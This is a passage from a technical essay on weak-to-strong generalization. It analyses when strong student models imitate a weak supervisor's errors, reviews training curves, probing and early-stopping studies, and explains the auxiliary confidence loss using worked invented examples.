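| Right | Wrong | No | Loss falls late | Loss falls late | Loss falls early |
| Wrong | Right | No | Loss falls late | Loss falls early | Loss falls early where the true pattern is also easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Low loss throughout | Loss rises, then falls | Low loss throughout |

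Latent knowledge and a shared pattern make the same predictions when the student's prior answer is right. Most of a strong student's prior answers are right, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from ordinary accuracy curves. The useful cases for distinguishing them are those where the student's prior answer was wrong.

Suppose the student gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, and the weak label is wrong in the same way. Its loss on that example is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. If the student's prior answers determine the order of learning, the loss should stay near 0.1, because the label already matches its answer. If the student is instead learning the true pattern from other examples, the probability it gives the wrong answer will fall, despite the label. When that probability reaches 0.1, the loss will have risen to 2.3, and it will fall again only when the student memorizes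 or imitates the error. The models in *Reason to Rote* followed the later part of this path on mislabelled sums, but the paper doesn't sort the sums by what the models would have answered before training.

The other useful comparison is between the two cells where the student disagrees with the label. The student should start out equally confident in both, since otherwise one cell would begin with a higher loss. If only the prior answer matters, a student that assigns 90% probability to a false answer should change it as slowly as one that assigns 90% to a true answer. If the correct labels share a pattern, the student should change the false answer sooner. The experimenter would also need to match the cells on the supervisor's confidence and on difficulty, because supervisors tend to make mistakes on hard questions.

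The student may have latent knowledge of the truth even when its prior answer is wrong, perhaps because it misread the format, and a correct label would then be easy to learn. WeaklyKnown facts are an example. But this possibility makes the latent-knowledge explanation hard to refute unless the experimenter fixes a measure of knowledge in advance. For yes-or-no questions, an occasional correct sample is not a good measure, because guessing would often produce one. Averaging the student's probabilities over many prompts and answer orders would be better.

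Nobody appears to have published the full test, though several experiments come close. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions and four base models, with separate training sets for three of the four combinations of right or wrong model answer and right or wrong label. It omitted the combination that matters most for weak supervision, where the model is right and the label is wrong. On questions the models got wrong, training on their own wrong answers gave better final accuracy than training on the correct ones in 45 of 48 comparisons. Agreement with the model's prior answer evidently matters a good deal, but final accuracy on other questions doesn't show how quickly a model fits its labels. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) addresses speed more directly. It reports that when a model is confident in a wrong answer, the correct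 label is hard to learn and convergence is slow or unstable. This favours the view that the prior answer determines the order of learning, although the paper doesn't compare this case with one where the model is confident in a right answer and the label is wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* covers all four cells, but it defines them by the answers of a strong model fine-tuned on true labels instead of the student's prior answers. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, it reports the student's accuracy on questions where that strong model and the supervisor disagreed. Those figures imply that the student gave the supervisor's answer on 59% of these training questions when the supervisor was right and 44% when it was wrong. On new questions, the shares were 42% and 28%.

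So correct labels had an advantage even where the strong model's own answer was wrong, as we would expect if there were a shared pattern. This is weak evidence, though, because fine-tuning on true labels may have changed what the strong model knew, and the student was trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards it for keeping its own answers. The figures also come from the end of training, so they can't show which labels the student fitted first.

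## OpenAI's training curves for reward models and language tasks

Scores taken during training can show some of the order in which a student fitted its labels, which final scores can't. Burns and colleagues published curves of these scores with the original weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, and later papers cite the curves as evidence that training for too long makes students worse.

### The models and the tasks

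All the supervisors and students in these experiments shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. They were base models, which OpenAI had pretrained but not turned into chatbots. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues describe the size gap between a supervisor and its student in terms of this computation, so a large gap means the student's pretraining used far more.

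The topics of the 22 language datasets include ethics, common sense, sentiment and reading comprehension. For multiple-choice datasets, the researchers paired each question with one candidate answer at a time and asked whether that answer was correct. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. Each student trained for two epochs.

Reward modelling trains a model to score chatbot replies, and developers can then use the scores to train the chatbot. OpenAI's private dataset for ChatGPT contains conversations with several possible replies, and records which of two replies a human labeller preferred. The model gives the replies scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the difference between them determines its prediction:

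$$P(\text{second reply preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(s_1 - s_2)}$$

For example, if the second reply scores one point higher, the model predicts with 73% probability that the labeller preferred it. The students trained for one epoch, using the weak supervisor's probabilities as weak labels. The "true" label is a person's preference, and people disagree about replies, so even an excellent judge would get some comparisons wrong.

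Burns and colleagues also chose checkpoints differently for the two tasks. On the language tasks, they normally reported the checkpoint that best matched the weak labels on held-out questions, while on reward modelling they reported the last one.

### Accuracy during training

On reward modelling, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when the size gap between student and supervisor was small. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first but started dropping well before the end of the epoch.

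Early stopping with ground-truth labels typically added about 5 percentage points of PGR. Plain training usually recovered only a tenth of the gap here, so this is a large improvement, but most of the gap remains.

The language tasks showed the same pattern, with larger gains. PGR at the best checkpoint was about 15 points higher than at the end of training and about 10 points higher than at the checkpoint chosen with weak labels. When the size gap between supervisor and student was large, the advantage over the checkpoint chosen with weak labels reached about 15 points, but adding the auxiliary confidence loss reduced it to about 5.

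The gains are smaller on reward modelling than on the language tasks, but reward modelling gives cleaner evidence of error imitation because the decline began within the first pass through the data. The language students trained on their data twice, so memorization could have contributed to their decline.

Another experiment on reward modelling tested whether making the task more familiar would help. Before using any weak labels, the researchers trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, good and bad alike, without telling it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Ground-truth early stopping still added to that, bringing PGR to about 30–40%. So the extra familiarity improved the result without removing the benefit of stopping early. That fits the Bayesian version of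 the latent-knowledge account. (Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have given the student hints about what a good reply looks like.)

A fall in accuracy could also mean that fine-tuning was damaging the student more generally. The best evidence against this comes from an experiment with artificial errors, in which Burns and colleagues tracked the student's agreement with the supervisor throughout training on three language datasets. From these curves, they reported that students often generalize first and learn the weak model's errors afterwards. For reward modelling, the published curves show accuracy, while the agreement figures compare students of different sizes. Imitation is still the most likely explanation for the fall in reward-modelling accuracy, but this is an inference.

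Later work mostly supports the finding that strong students overfit to weak labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found significant overfitting to wrong labels in three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks, reported in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* They warn that simply filtering out the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that students do badly on hard problems. Their results concern how much students overfit, not when. *From Linear to Nonlinear* provides evidence on timing. Its small networks often got worse after their early phase, then levelled off at about the supervisor's accuracy or below it.

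EleutherAI's open-model replication is harder to interpret. It used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, so its scores don't show what longer training would have done. It also used a trained student to relabel the data, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels. A copy that imitated those labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student, and one that overfitted less would do better. Scores had not consistently improved after two rounds of this, perhaps because overfitting did these students little harm. But the student had only 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor, which by EleutherAI's rule of thumb means about 256 times as much pretraining compute. OpenAI saw the clearest decline at its largest gaps between student and supervisor, which were far bigger.

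### How noise inflates the best checkpoint

Ground-truth early stopping picks the highest of many noisy scores, so part of its advantage is luck. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may make their best accuracies slightly too high.

An invented example gives a sense of the size. Suppose a student's real accuracy stays at 70% and the experimenters test 20 checkpoints on the same 1,000 questions. Any two checkpoints differ in whether they are right on about 100 of those questions, with the differences going equally often in each direction. If these fluctuations are independent, each score has a standard deviation, relative to the others, of

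$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

On average, the highest of 20 such scores is about 1.9 standard deviations, or 1.3 points, above the mean. If the ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, early stopping will appear to add almost 7 points of PGR even if the student's accuracy never changed. With 10,000 test questions, this false gain in PGR drops to about 2 points.

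So luck could account for some of the 5-point gain on reward modelling, but it doesn't explain the difference between small and large size gaps. Noise moves PGR most when the supervisor and ceiling are close in accuracy, so luck alone should make early stopping look most useful for small gaps. But Burns and colleagues found overfitting for large gaps. A cleaner estimate would choose the checkpoint with one set of true labels and measure its accuracy on another.

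### Larger students copy less and still decline more

With plain fine-tuning, students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if a student also gives some of its supervisor's wrong answers. But larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially on questions that the supervisor got wrong. Overall agreement fell with student size on the language tasks, chess and reward modelling. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because they had trained the students to fit the supervisors' labels and larger models have more capacity to do so.

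This seems to conflict with the training curves. If larger students copy fewer errors, why do they show the clearest decline?

Agreement at the end of training is a level, while the decline depends on a change. In the notation for two-answer questions, where $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy and $r$ and $e$ are the student's rates of agreement with it where it is right and wrong, accuracy changes between two checkpoints by

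$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = w\,\Delta r - (1-w)\,\Delta e$$

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls when $e$ rises more than 2.3 times as much as $r$. These invented students show how both of OpenAI's findings can be true.

| | $r$, early → late | $e$, early → late | Accuracy, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small student | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 68.5% → 73.3% |
| Large student | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.30 → 0.50 | 86.1% → 82.2% |

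The small student makes many of the same mistakes as its supervisor from the start, because the two have similar abilities. Further training raises $e$ only a little, and the student is still learning things that the supervisor gets right. The large student already knows most of those things and begins by correcting 70% of the supervisor's errors, so it has little left to learn from the supervisor and many corrections to lose. By the end, it copies half of the supervisor's errors and the small student copies three quarters, but only the large student has become less accurate.

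This would reconcile the results, but the early values of $e$ are guesses. Plotting $e$ over time for students of each size would test the explanation directly.

Agreement also falls with size partly because a larger model makes fewer mistakes of its own that could match the supervisor's, which is unrelated to copying. Comparing each student's $e$ with that of a ceiling model of the same size would correct for this.

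Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They cite earlier research on distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs), which found that models fit each other's predictions surprisingly badly even when they have the capacity to fit them well. But they warn that this may make their results too optimistic. Nothing in particular in pretraining would have taught their students how a small model goes wrong, but a future model pretrained on vast amounts of human writing may already be very good at predicting human mistakes. A human supervisor's errors could then be much easier to imitate.

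### Comparing students with their starting points

PGR compares a student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with the same model before fine-tuning. This matters for chess because the pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, so the models could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning (zero-shot). Larger models solved more of them.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned chess students for five epochs on 50,000 puzzles. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than they had been zero-shot. A student can lose accuracy and still have a good PGR. For example, if a model solves 45% of puzzles before training and 40% afterwards, with a supervisor at 20% and a ceiling at 60%, its PGR is 0.5.

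The simplest explanation is that the student learned to play the supervisor's bad moves. But it could have memorized training examples over five epochs, and these results are from the end of training, so they don't show whether the student improved first.

In another chess experiment from the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only. On the hardest puzzles, these models did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse, although none of their labels came from a weak supervisor. A weak supervisor's correct labels probably come mostly from easy puzzles too, so a student could lose skill on hard puzzles because of what it practises, without copying any particular mistake. To tell the two explanations apart, one could count how often the student plays the supervisor's exact move on puzzles that it solved before fine-tuning but failed afterwards.

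Prompting gave more encouraging results on the language tasks. For seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues put five examples labelled by the weak supervisor in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the student. This worked badly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat plain fine-tuning on all the weak labels.

In the largest models, five labeled examples were enough to elicit most of what plain fine-tuning achieved. This is good evidence for latent knowledge, because so few labels can tell a model what the task is but can hardly teach it the detailed pattern of a supervisor's mistakes. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar tasks, because versions of these datasets may have appeared in the pretraining data, which the researchers suspect helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

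### Whether late imitation erases knowledge

A student that starts giving wrong answers may have lost its knowledge of the right ones, or it may still represent them internally without using them. Burns and colleagues looked for this knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input while the model stays fixed. They trained the probe on true labels, using the activations just before the output layer. The figures are averages over some of the language tasks.

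| Fine-tuning of the model | What gives the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probe trained on true labels | 72% |
| Weak labels | Probe trained on true labels | 78% |
| True labels | The model itself | 82% |

The probe improved by 6 points after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, closing 60% of the distance to a model fine-tuned on true labels. It should have done worse if the fine-tuning had destroyed much of the student's knowledge. The probe also did noticeably better than the student's own answers after plain fine-tuning, so the student's activations contained information about the truth that its answers didn't reflect.

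This linear structure seems to matter for weak-to-strong training more generally. Yao and colleagues studied pretraining checkpoints and found that students did better when they represented concepts more clearly as linear directions in their activations.

The probe is limited evidence about late imitation because it compares the model only before and after fine-tuning. The score could have been 80% when accuracy peaked and then fallen to 78% as imitation began. The probe is also trained on true labels, so some of its accuracy may come from those labels rather than from what the student had already learned. Because it needs true labels, it can't recover the student's knowledge on tasks where nobody has them.

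*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, March 2026) tracks hidden knowledge in seven combinations of image network and dataset during training on randomly corrupted labels. At regular intervals, Ketha and Ramaswamy built probes from the same corrupted labels that the network was learning, without a separate set of true labels. One probe represents each class by the main direction of the activations of all images with that label, then assigns a new image to the class with the closest direction. Another represents each class by many directions.

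In most cases, the probes' accuracy on new images rose with the network's accuracy up to the early peak. The network's accuracy then fell steeply, while the accuracy of the probes on the best layers fell less and levelled off higher. When the researchers replaced the weights of the network's output layer with the class directions from the simpler probe, many networks regained much of the lost accuracy without further training. In those networks, the damage was largely in how the network turned its final representation into an answer.

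When the researchers made the change at epoch 40 and then resumed ordinary training, accuracy often fell again, though usually not as far as it would have without the change.

The main result had exceptions. On ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, the replacement often lowered accuracy, especially at lower levels of corruption. When they used ordinary logistic regression as the probe, in most cases its accuracy declined along with the network's at at least one or two layers. They suspect this probe does worse because it is trained to fit the corrupted labels, whereas the other probes only summarize each class.

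Some of the probes' success may not reflect anything the network learned. The many-direction probe scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. On early layers of ResNet-18 with heavy corruption, it even beat the trained network's best accuracy. A high probe score late in training therefore doesn't prove that the network has preserved earlier learning. The restored output layers are better evidence because their accuracy rose and fell with the network's own training.

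This method also seems unlikely to recover the truth from a weak supervisor's labels. Suppose 40% of digit images get a new label drawn at random from all ten. Among the images labelled 3, 64% are still really 3s and each other digit makes up only 4%, so the main direction of the group will mostly reflect what 3s look like. But if a supervisor relies on word overlap, the examples it labels "yes" will have word overlap in common as well as correct answers, so a class direction built from them would partly encode the supervisor's mistake.

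EleutherAI trained probes on weak labels, using the activations of the pretrained Llama student. The probes did worse than plain weak-to-strong training on many datasets, with occasional exceptions. The experiment doesn't directly test Ketha and Ramaswamy's method, because EleutherAI used other kinds of probes and applied them before fine-tuning. But the result suggests that a student's hidden knowledge is much harder to find when the errors come from a real supervisor and no true labels are available.

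So when students imitate their supervisors' errors late in training, they probably keep much of their own knowledge, at least on OpenAI's language tasks. This may not be true of the chess students, since nobody has reported probing them.

### What average curves leave out

A curve that rises and then falls is evidence, but not proof, that the student learned the truth first and its supervisor's errors second. In this invented example, the supervisor is again right 70% of the time.

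| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ (agreement where supervisor is right) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| $e$ (agreement where supervisor is wrong) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 84.7% |

This student copies the supervisor's errors at a constant rate from the start, but its accuracy doesn't peak until the third checkpoint, when the gains on other questions become too small to offset the newly copied errors. A student that copied no errors until the third checkpoint could have a similar accuracy curve. Distinguishing the two requires $r$ and $e$ at each checkpoint, so the agreement curves on three datasets are stronger evidence than the many accuracy curves.

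Even $e$ is an average, so its curve doesn't show which errors the student copied. If a student copies 100 of the supervisor's 300 errors at its peak and 200 at the end, it may have kept the original 100 and added another 100, or it may have corrected 50 of them and picked up 150 others. Some errors may follow such an obvious rule that the student learned them before most of the truth, while others may be ones it never learned.

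The curves also come from test questions, so they don't show the order in which a student fits the labels it trains on. Showing that order would require recording the student's prediction on every training question at each checkpoint, as in the four-cell test.

OpenAI's figures for the benefit of early stopping also hide differences between tasks, because they are medians over many pairs of models and, for language, many datasets. A median gain of 15 points is compatible with a large decline on some tasks and none on others. The paper plots individual curves for some of the language tasks, but for confidentiality it replaces the dataset names with numbers in a random order. The curves differ, but readers can't tell whether the earliest declines occur on, say, the sentiment tasks or the ethics ones, which might have shown what kind of error students learn first.

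## Stopping early without true labels

Ground-truth early stopping chooses the checkpoint using true labels, which are unavailable in weak supervision. OpenAI's gains of 5 to 15 points of PGR are therefore roughly the most that early stopping could have added in those runs. A usable method has to choose the checkpoint without true labels.

### Why validation on weak labels stops too late

The obvious substitute is to hold back some weakly labelled questions and stop when the student's agreement with those labels stops rising. With $w$, $r$ and $e$ defined as before, agreement changes between checkpoints by

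$$\Delta\,\text{agreement} = w\,\Delta r + (1-w)\,\Delta e$$

The formula for true accuracy is the same except for a minus sign before the second term.

On a test of 1,000 questions, each additional supervisor error that the student copies raises its agreement with the supervisor by 0.1 percentage points and lowers its true accuracy by the same amount. True accuracy peaks when newly copied errors cancel out the gains on questions that the supervisor got right. Both changes raise agreement, so the validation score is still rising at that point and doesn't indicate that training should stop.

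In the earlier example with five checkpoints, true accuracy peaked at 86.2% at the third, where agreement with the weak labels was 75.4%. By the fifth, agreement had reached 81.1% and true accuracy had dropped to 84.7%. Someone validating on weak labels would therefore pick the fifth. A bigger validation set wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of agreement more precise.

Random errors don't cause this problem. If a student has the same true accuracy $a$ on correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, then $r = a$ and $e = 1 - a$. With 70% of the labels correct, agreement is $0.3 + 0.4a$, so agreement and true accuracy peak together, although a one-point change in accuracy changes agreement by only 0.4 points.

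Weak labels can also reveal memorization or general damage, since both lower $r$. That may be why they helped somewhat on OpenAI's language tasks, where they captured perhaps a third of the gain possible with true labels. EleutherAI, which also used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, concluded that developers would still need to verify how a student had generalized, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

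### A fixed training budget

The simplest rule is to stop after a small number of training steps fixed in advance, perhaps tuned on similar tasks with known answers. This assumes that accuracy on the new task will peak at about the same point.

In the reward-modelling experiments of Burns and colleagues, accuracy peaked earlier when the size gap between student and supervisor was large. This is a reason to doubt that a training budget tuned on small gaps would suit large ones. It would be too long, and imitation does the most harm when the gap is large. However, five weakly labelled examples in a prompt were enough for their largest student, so a very small budget can sometimes work.

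Nobody seems to have published a test of a preset training budget for weak-to-strong students. The closest evidence comes from self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers, because accuracy there often rises and then falls too. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 answers to each problem, then rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, the peak came between 37% and 55% of the way through the first pass over the data. On the easier MATH dataset, accuracy collapsed only when training ran for more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps, so a budget tuned on MATH would have been far too long for DAPO.

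The best time to stop also depends on the training method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each on the same base model and mathematics problems. The best checkpoint came as early as round 4 for one method and as late as round 9 for others. The timing varied less when they kept the method and changed the model or the task. The simplest method peaked at round 4 in the original setting, round 5 with a different model and round 6 on programming problems. A training budget may therefore carry over between similar runs, but this comparison covers only three.

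### Signals from the student's predictions

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that needs no validation set. After each epoch, the experimenter counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, and averages this count over the last few epochs. The experimenter saves the network whenever the average reaches a new low, and stops training after several epochs in a row without a new low.

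The assumption is that predictions settle while the network learns the real pattern, then become unstable as it starts to fit wrong labels. In one experiment with 40% random noise, the network's predictions became unstable even on correctly labelled images. After test accuracy peaked, it failed to classify more than half of those images correctly for eight epochs running.

On image classifiers trained with noisy labels, Label Wave chose a checkpoint within about one percentage point of the best. This held across many datasets, networks and types of noise, including labels from human annotators and artificial errors that depended on the image. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, it reached 81.6% accuracy, while ordinary validation reached 80.3% when 5% of the training data was held out and 77.4% when 30% was. Part of this advantage comes from having more data to train on. The only text experiment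 used a small three-layer network to classify news articles, where Label Wave reached 42.1% and the best checkpoint 42.6%.

Applying it to weak-to-strong training is harder in practice because a student can pass its peak before there are two epochs to compare. Counting the changes every few hundred steps on a fixed set of questions would solve that. A more serious problem is that a student can learn a systematic error without any period of instability.

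With two possible answers, every changed prediction either corrects a mistake or introduces one. The number of changes is corrections plus new mistakes, and the gain in correct answers is corrections minus new mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student answers the same 10,000 questions at regular intervals, copying errors at a steady rate while it gradually runs out of things to learn.

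| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Errors newly copied | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Predictions changed | 950 | 550 | 350 | 250 | 200 |
| Net change in correct answers | +650 | +250 | +50 | −50 | −100 |

Accuracy peaks after the third interval, but the number of changed predictions is still falling at the fifth, so Label Wave would continue training. That number would reach a minimum only if copying sped up by more than learning slowed down. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may fail when there is very little noise or when strong regularization prevents the unstable stage, but they add that early stopping may not be necessary in those cases. That doesn't apply to the student in the table, whose accuracy falls without any unstable stage.

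Stable predictions can also be wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small language model trained to agree with its own majority answer. By training step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated science questions, even when its working contained the correct result. It still received the full reward because its sampled answers all agreed.

A sudden change in consistency may be more informative than its level. In the DAPO run, the share of answers matching the majority jumped as accuracy collapsed, and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from the original model's. Shafayat and colleagues could measure the jump in agreement and the shift in probabilities without true labels. But these signals appeared with the collapse, so anyone using them would need to go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models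 beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several other safeguards for majority-vote training, but cautions that while they make the model less likely to confirm its own mistakes, the reward still depends on its own answers.

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test on language models. In each round of self-training, the model generates new questions and answers. The researchers fitted a small language model to the previous round's text, then measured how much worse it predicted the new round's text. They stopped when this difference stayed below 10% of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They took this to mean that the new data contained little the model hadn't already seen. The figures are averages over the six methods.

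| How the checkpoint was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last of 15 rounds | 39.0% |
| Label-free signal | 46.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | 47.0% |
| Best checkpoint on the test itself | 47.2% |

The label-free signal captured about 90% of the possible gain. It was less reliable when the task changed. After a switch from mathematics to programming, the signal came two rounds after the peak when it was still based on the mathematics text. Refitting the small model on programming text fixed the delay.

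This method doesn't carry over directly to weak-to-strong training. The student trains on a fixed set of labels, so successive batches all come from the same source and the signal would be close to zero from the start. The cause of the decline may also differ. When Shafayat and colleagues generated all the labels in advance with the original model, training became much more stable, which suggests the collapse came largely from the model changing its own labels. Weak-to-strong students get worse even though their labels stay the same. There appears to be no published test of Label Wave or any similar label-free stopping rule on weak-to-strong language models.

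### A small trusted set

The third option is to have careful people label a few hundred questions, test every checkpoint on them, and keep the checkpoint that scores best. This assumes that the labels are correct and that the questions resemble the ones that matter.

With 500 labels and a student that is 80% accurate, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

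so a single score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If a share $d$ of the questions changes between right and wrong, and accuracy falls by $\Delta$ overall, the standard error of the fall is $\sqrt{(d - \Delta^2)/500}$.

The table applies this to three invented students from earlier sections. A fall counts as detected if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The table assumes the fewest changed answers that could produce each fall. If more answers changed in both directions, the same fall would be harder to detect.

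| Fall in true accuracy | Questions that change | Standard error of the fall | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 76% | 15% | 1.7 points | over 99% |
| 86.1% to 82.2% | 8.1% | 1.3 points | about 87% |
| 86.2% to 84.7% | 5.7% | 1.1 points | about 29% |

So 500 labels should be enough to detect a fall of four points or more, but usually not a fall of about one point. A fall that small can still matter for PGR. If the ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, OpenAI's typical gain of 5 PGR points on reward modelling is only one point of accuracy. Detecting a one-point fall 80% of the time would take about 4,000 labels, even if only 5% of the answers changed.

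Trusted sets have worked well in self-training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used it to pick a checkpoint that was close to the best on every other test set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets. This was an easy case because the collapse was large. For weak-to-strong students, the published gains come from choosing and scoring checkpoints on the same true labels. There seems to be no test that uses a small, separate trusted set.

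One could also train on the trusted labels instead of using them for validation. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) compared the two uses on a range of language datasets. Without clean validation examples, methods for learning from weak labels did about as well as the weak labels themselves, or worse. With more than ten clean examples per class, training directly on them could beat the weak-label methods on most datasets. A set of 500 yes-or-no questions has around 250 per class, so one should check whether the student would do better by training on it before using it for early stopping.

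When a task is too hard for people to judge reliably, the trusted questions will probably be the easy ones, which the supervisor also tends to get right. On those questions the student's accuracy is $r$, which may keep rising while the student copies errors elsewhere. Using only easy trusted questions to decide when to stop could therefore lead to training for too long, just as using weak labels does.

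### What a single stopping time costs

On real tasks, even the best checkpoint is a compromise, because some correct labels take longer to learn than some of the supervisor's errors. The model that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned, for example, was most accurate when it had fitted only a small fraction of the Unknown facts, although all of them were true. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that an early-stopped student avoids this compromise in one mathematical setting, where it fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the mislabelled ones.

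Here is an invented test with 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones.

| Training steps | Easy questions correct (of 600) | Hard questions correct (of 400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 552 | 220 | 772 |
| 500 | 534 | 264 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 504 | 280 | 784 |

The best single stopping point gives 798 correct answers. Using the first checkpoint for easy questions and the last for hard ones would give 832, but this requires a way to tell them apart. Stopping at 200 steps also leaves 60 hard questions wrong that further training would have corrected, which is a bad tradeoff if the strong model is being used for the hard questions. In at least one solvable model, no single stopping time works for every target.

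Difficulty also affects when the decline begins. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model avoided the collapse for three full passes through them and ended up about as accurate as a model trained with true answers on the whole dataset. They could identify the easy problems without true labels by measuring how often the model's own answers agreed. Hard problems may therefore be the reason training on a mixed dataset has to stop early. Training only on easier problems can be an alternative to choosing a stopping time, although a student that never practises hard problems may do badly on them.

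### When an imperfect stop still helps

A stopping rule is worth using if it picks a checkpoint that is more accurate than the final one, even if it misses the peak. How hard that is depends on the shape of the accuracy curve.

If accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls, stopping anywhere between the peak and the end beats full training. Stopping before the peak also helps if accuracy is already above its final level. In the five-checkpoint example, stopping at the second, third or fourth checkpoint beats full training, but stopping at the first leaves accuracy 4.7 points lower. The further accuracy falls after the peak, the further a stop can be from the peak and still beat full training. Accuracy fell a long way in the self-training runs, which helps explain why stopping with the signal used by Wang and colleagues beat the last round for all six methods, by 3 to 14 points, even though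 it stopped more than a round too early on average.

Early stopping can gain much less when accuracy declines only slightly after a long rise, and a rule that stops too soon can easily do more harm than the imitation it prevents. If accuracy dips and then recovers, stopping during the dip can be worse than not stopping. If accuracy rises throughout, as it typically did for OpenAI's reward models at small size gaps, stopping early at any point loses accuracy.

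## Adding a loss for the student's own confidence

Early stopping ends training at the same point for every question. The auxiliary confidence loss instead lets training finish and changes the labels the student trains towards. It mixes the student's current answer into each weak label, so a wrong weak label is less likely to change that answer.

### How the loss works

For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the probability the student gives to "yes", $y$ the weak label, and $h$ the student's hard prediction, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Burns and colleagues use the loss

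$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, y) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, h)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own prediction counts. This equals a single cross-entropy loss against a mixed target:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,h$$

Suppose the weak label is 0.2, so the supervisor favours "no", while the student's hard prediction is 1. The last column shows the push on the student's score for "yes" if the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The strength of the push is the difference between the target and 0.7.

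| $\alpha$ | Target | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 towards "no" |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 towards "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 towards "no" |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.1 towards "yes" |

At $\alpha$ = 0.5 the push still points towards "no", but it fades once the student's probability has dropped to 0.6, so the student's answer stays "yes". What matters is whether the target is above 0.5. When the hard prediction is 1, this requires

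$$(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha > \frac{0.5 - y}{1 - y}$$

For a weak label of 0.2, $\alpha$ has to exceed 0.375. A hesitant label of 0.4 needs only 0.17, and a confident one of 0.05 needs 0.47. As $\alpha$ grows, the student's answer therefore prevails first where the supervisor is least sure. (The same holds in reverse when the hard prediction is 0.)

When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the target matches the student's current answer whatever the weak label is. The label then affects only how confident the student is trained to be. The student's answer to a question can still change, but only if training on other questions changes the rule it uses.

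### The threshold and the schedule

Burns and colleagues get hard predictions by thresholding $p$ at its median in each batch of 32 questions, rather than at the more obvious 0.5, so exactly half of the hard predictions are "yes". Early in training, a student might give "yes" a probability of around 0.6 on every question. Rounding at 0.5 would make every hard prediction "yes", and the loss would then train the student to always answer "yes". The median prevents this, and it suits their datasets because about half of the correct answers are "yes". Using the median made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped considerably in a few settings.

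The median also adds some noise, because a random batch of 32 questions from a balanced dataset rarely has exactly 16 correct answers of each kind. The count is off by about 2.2 on average, so even a perfect student would get about two wrong hard predictions per batch, usually on the questions where it was least sure. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 to limit this instability, since its batches were small.

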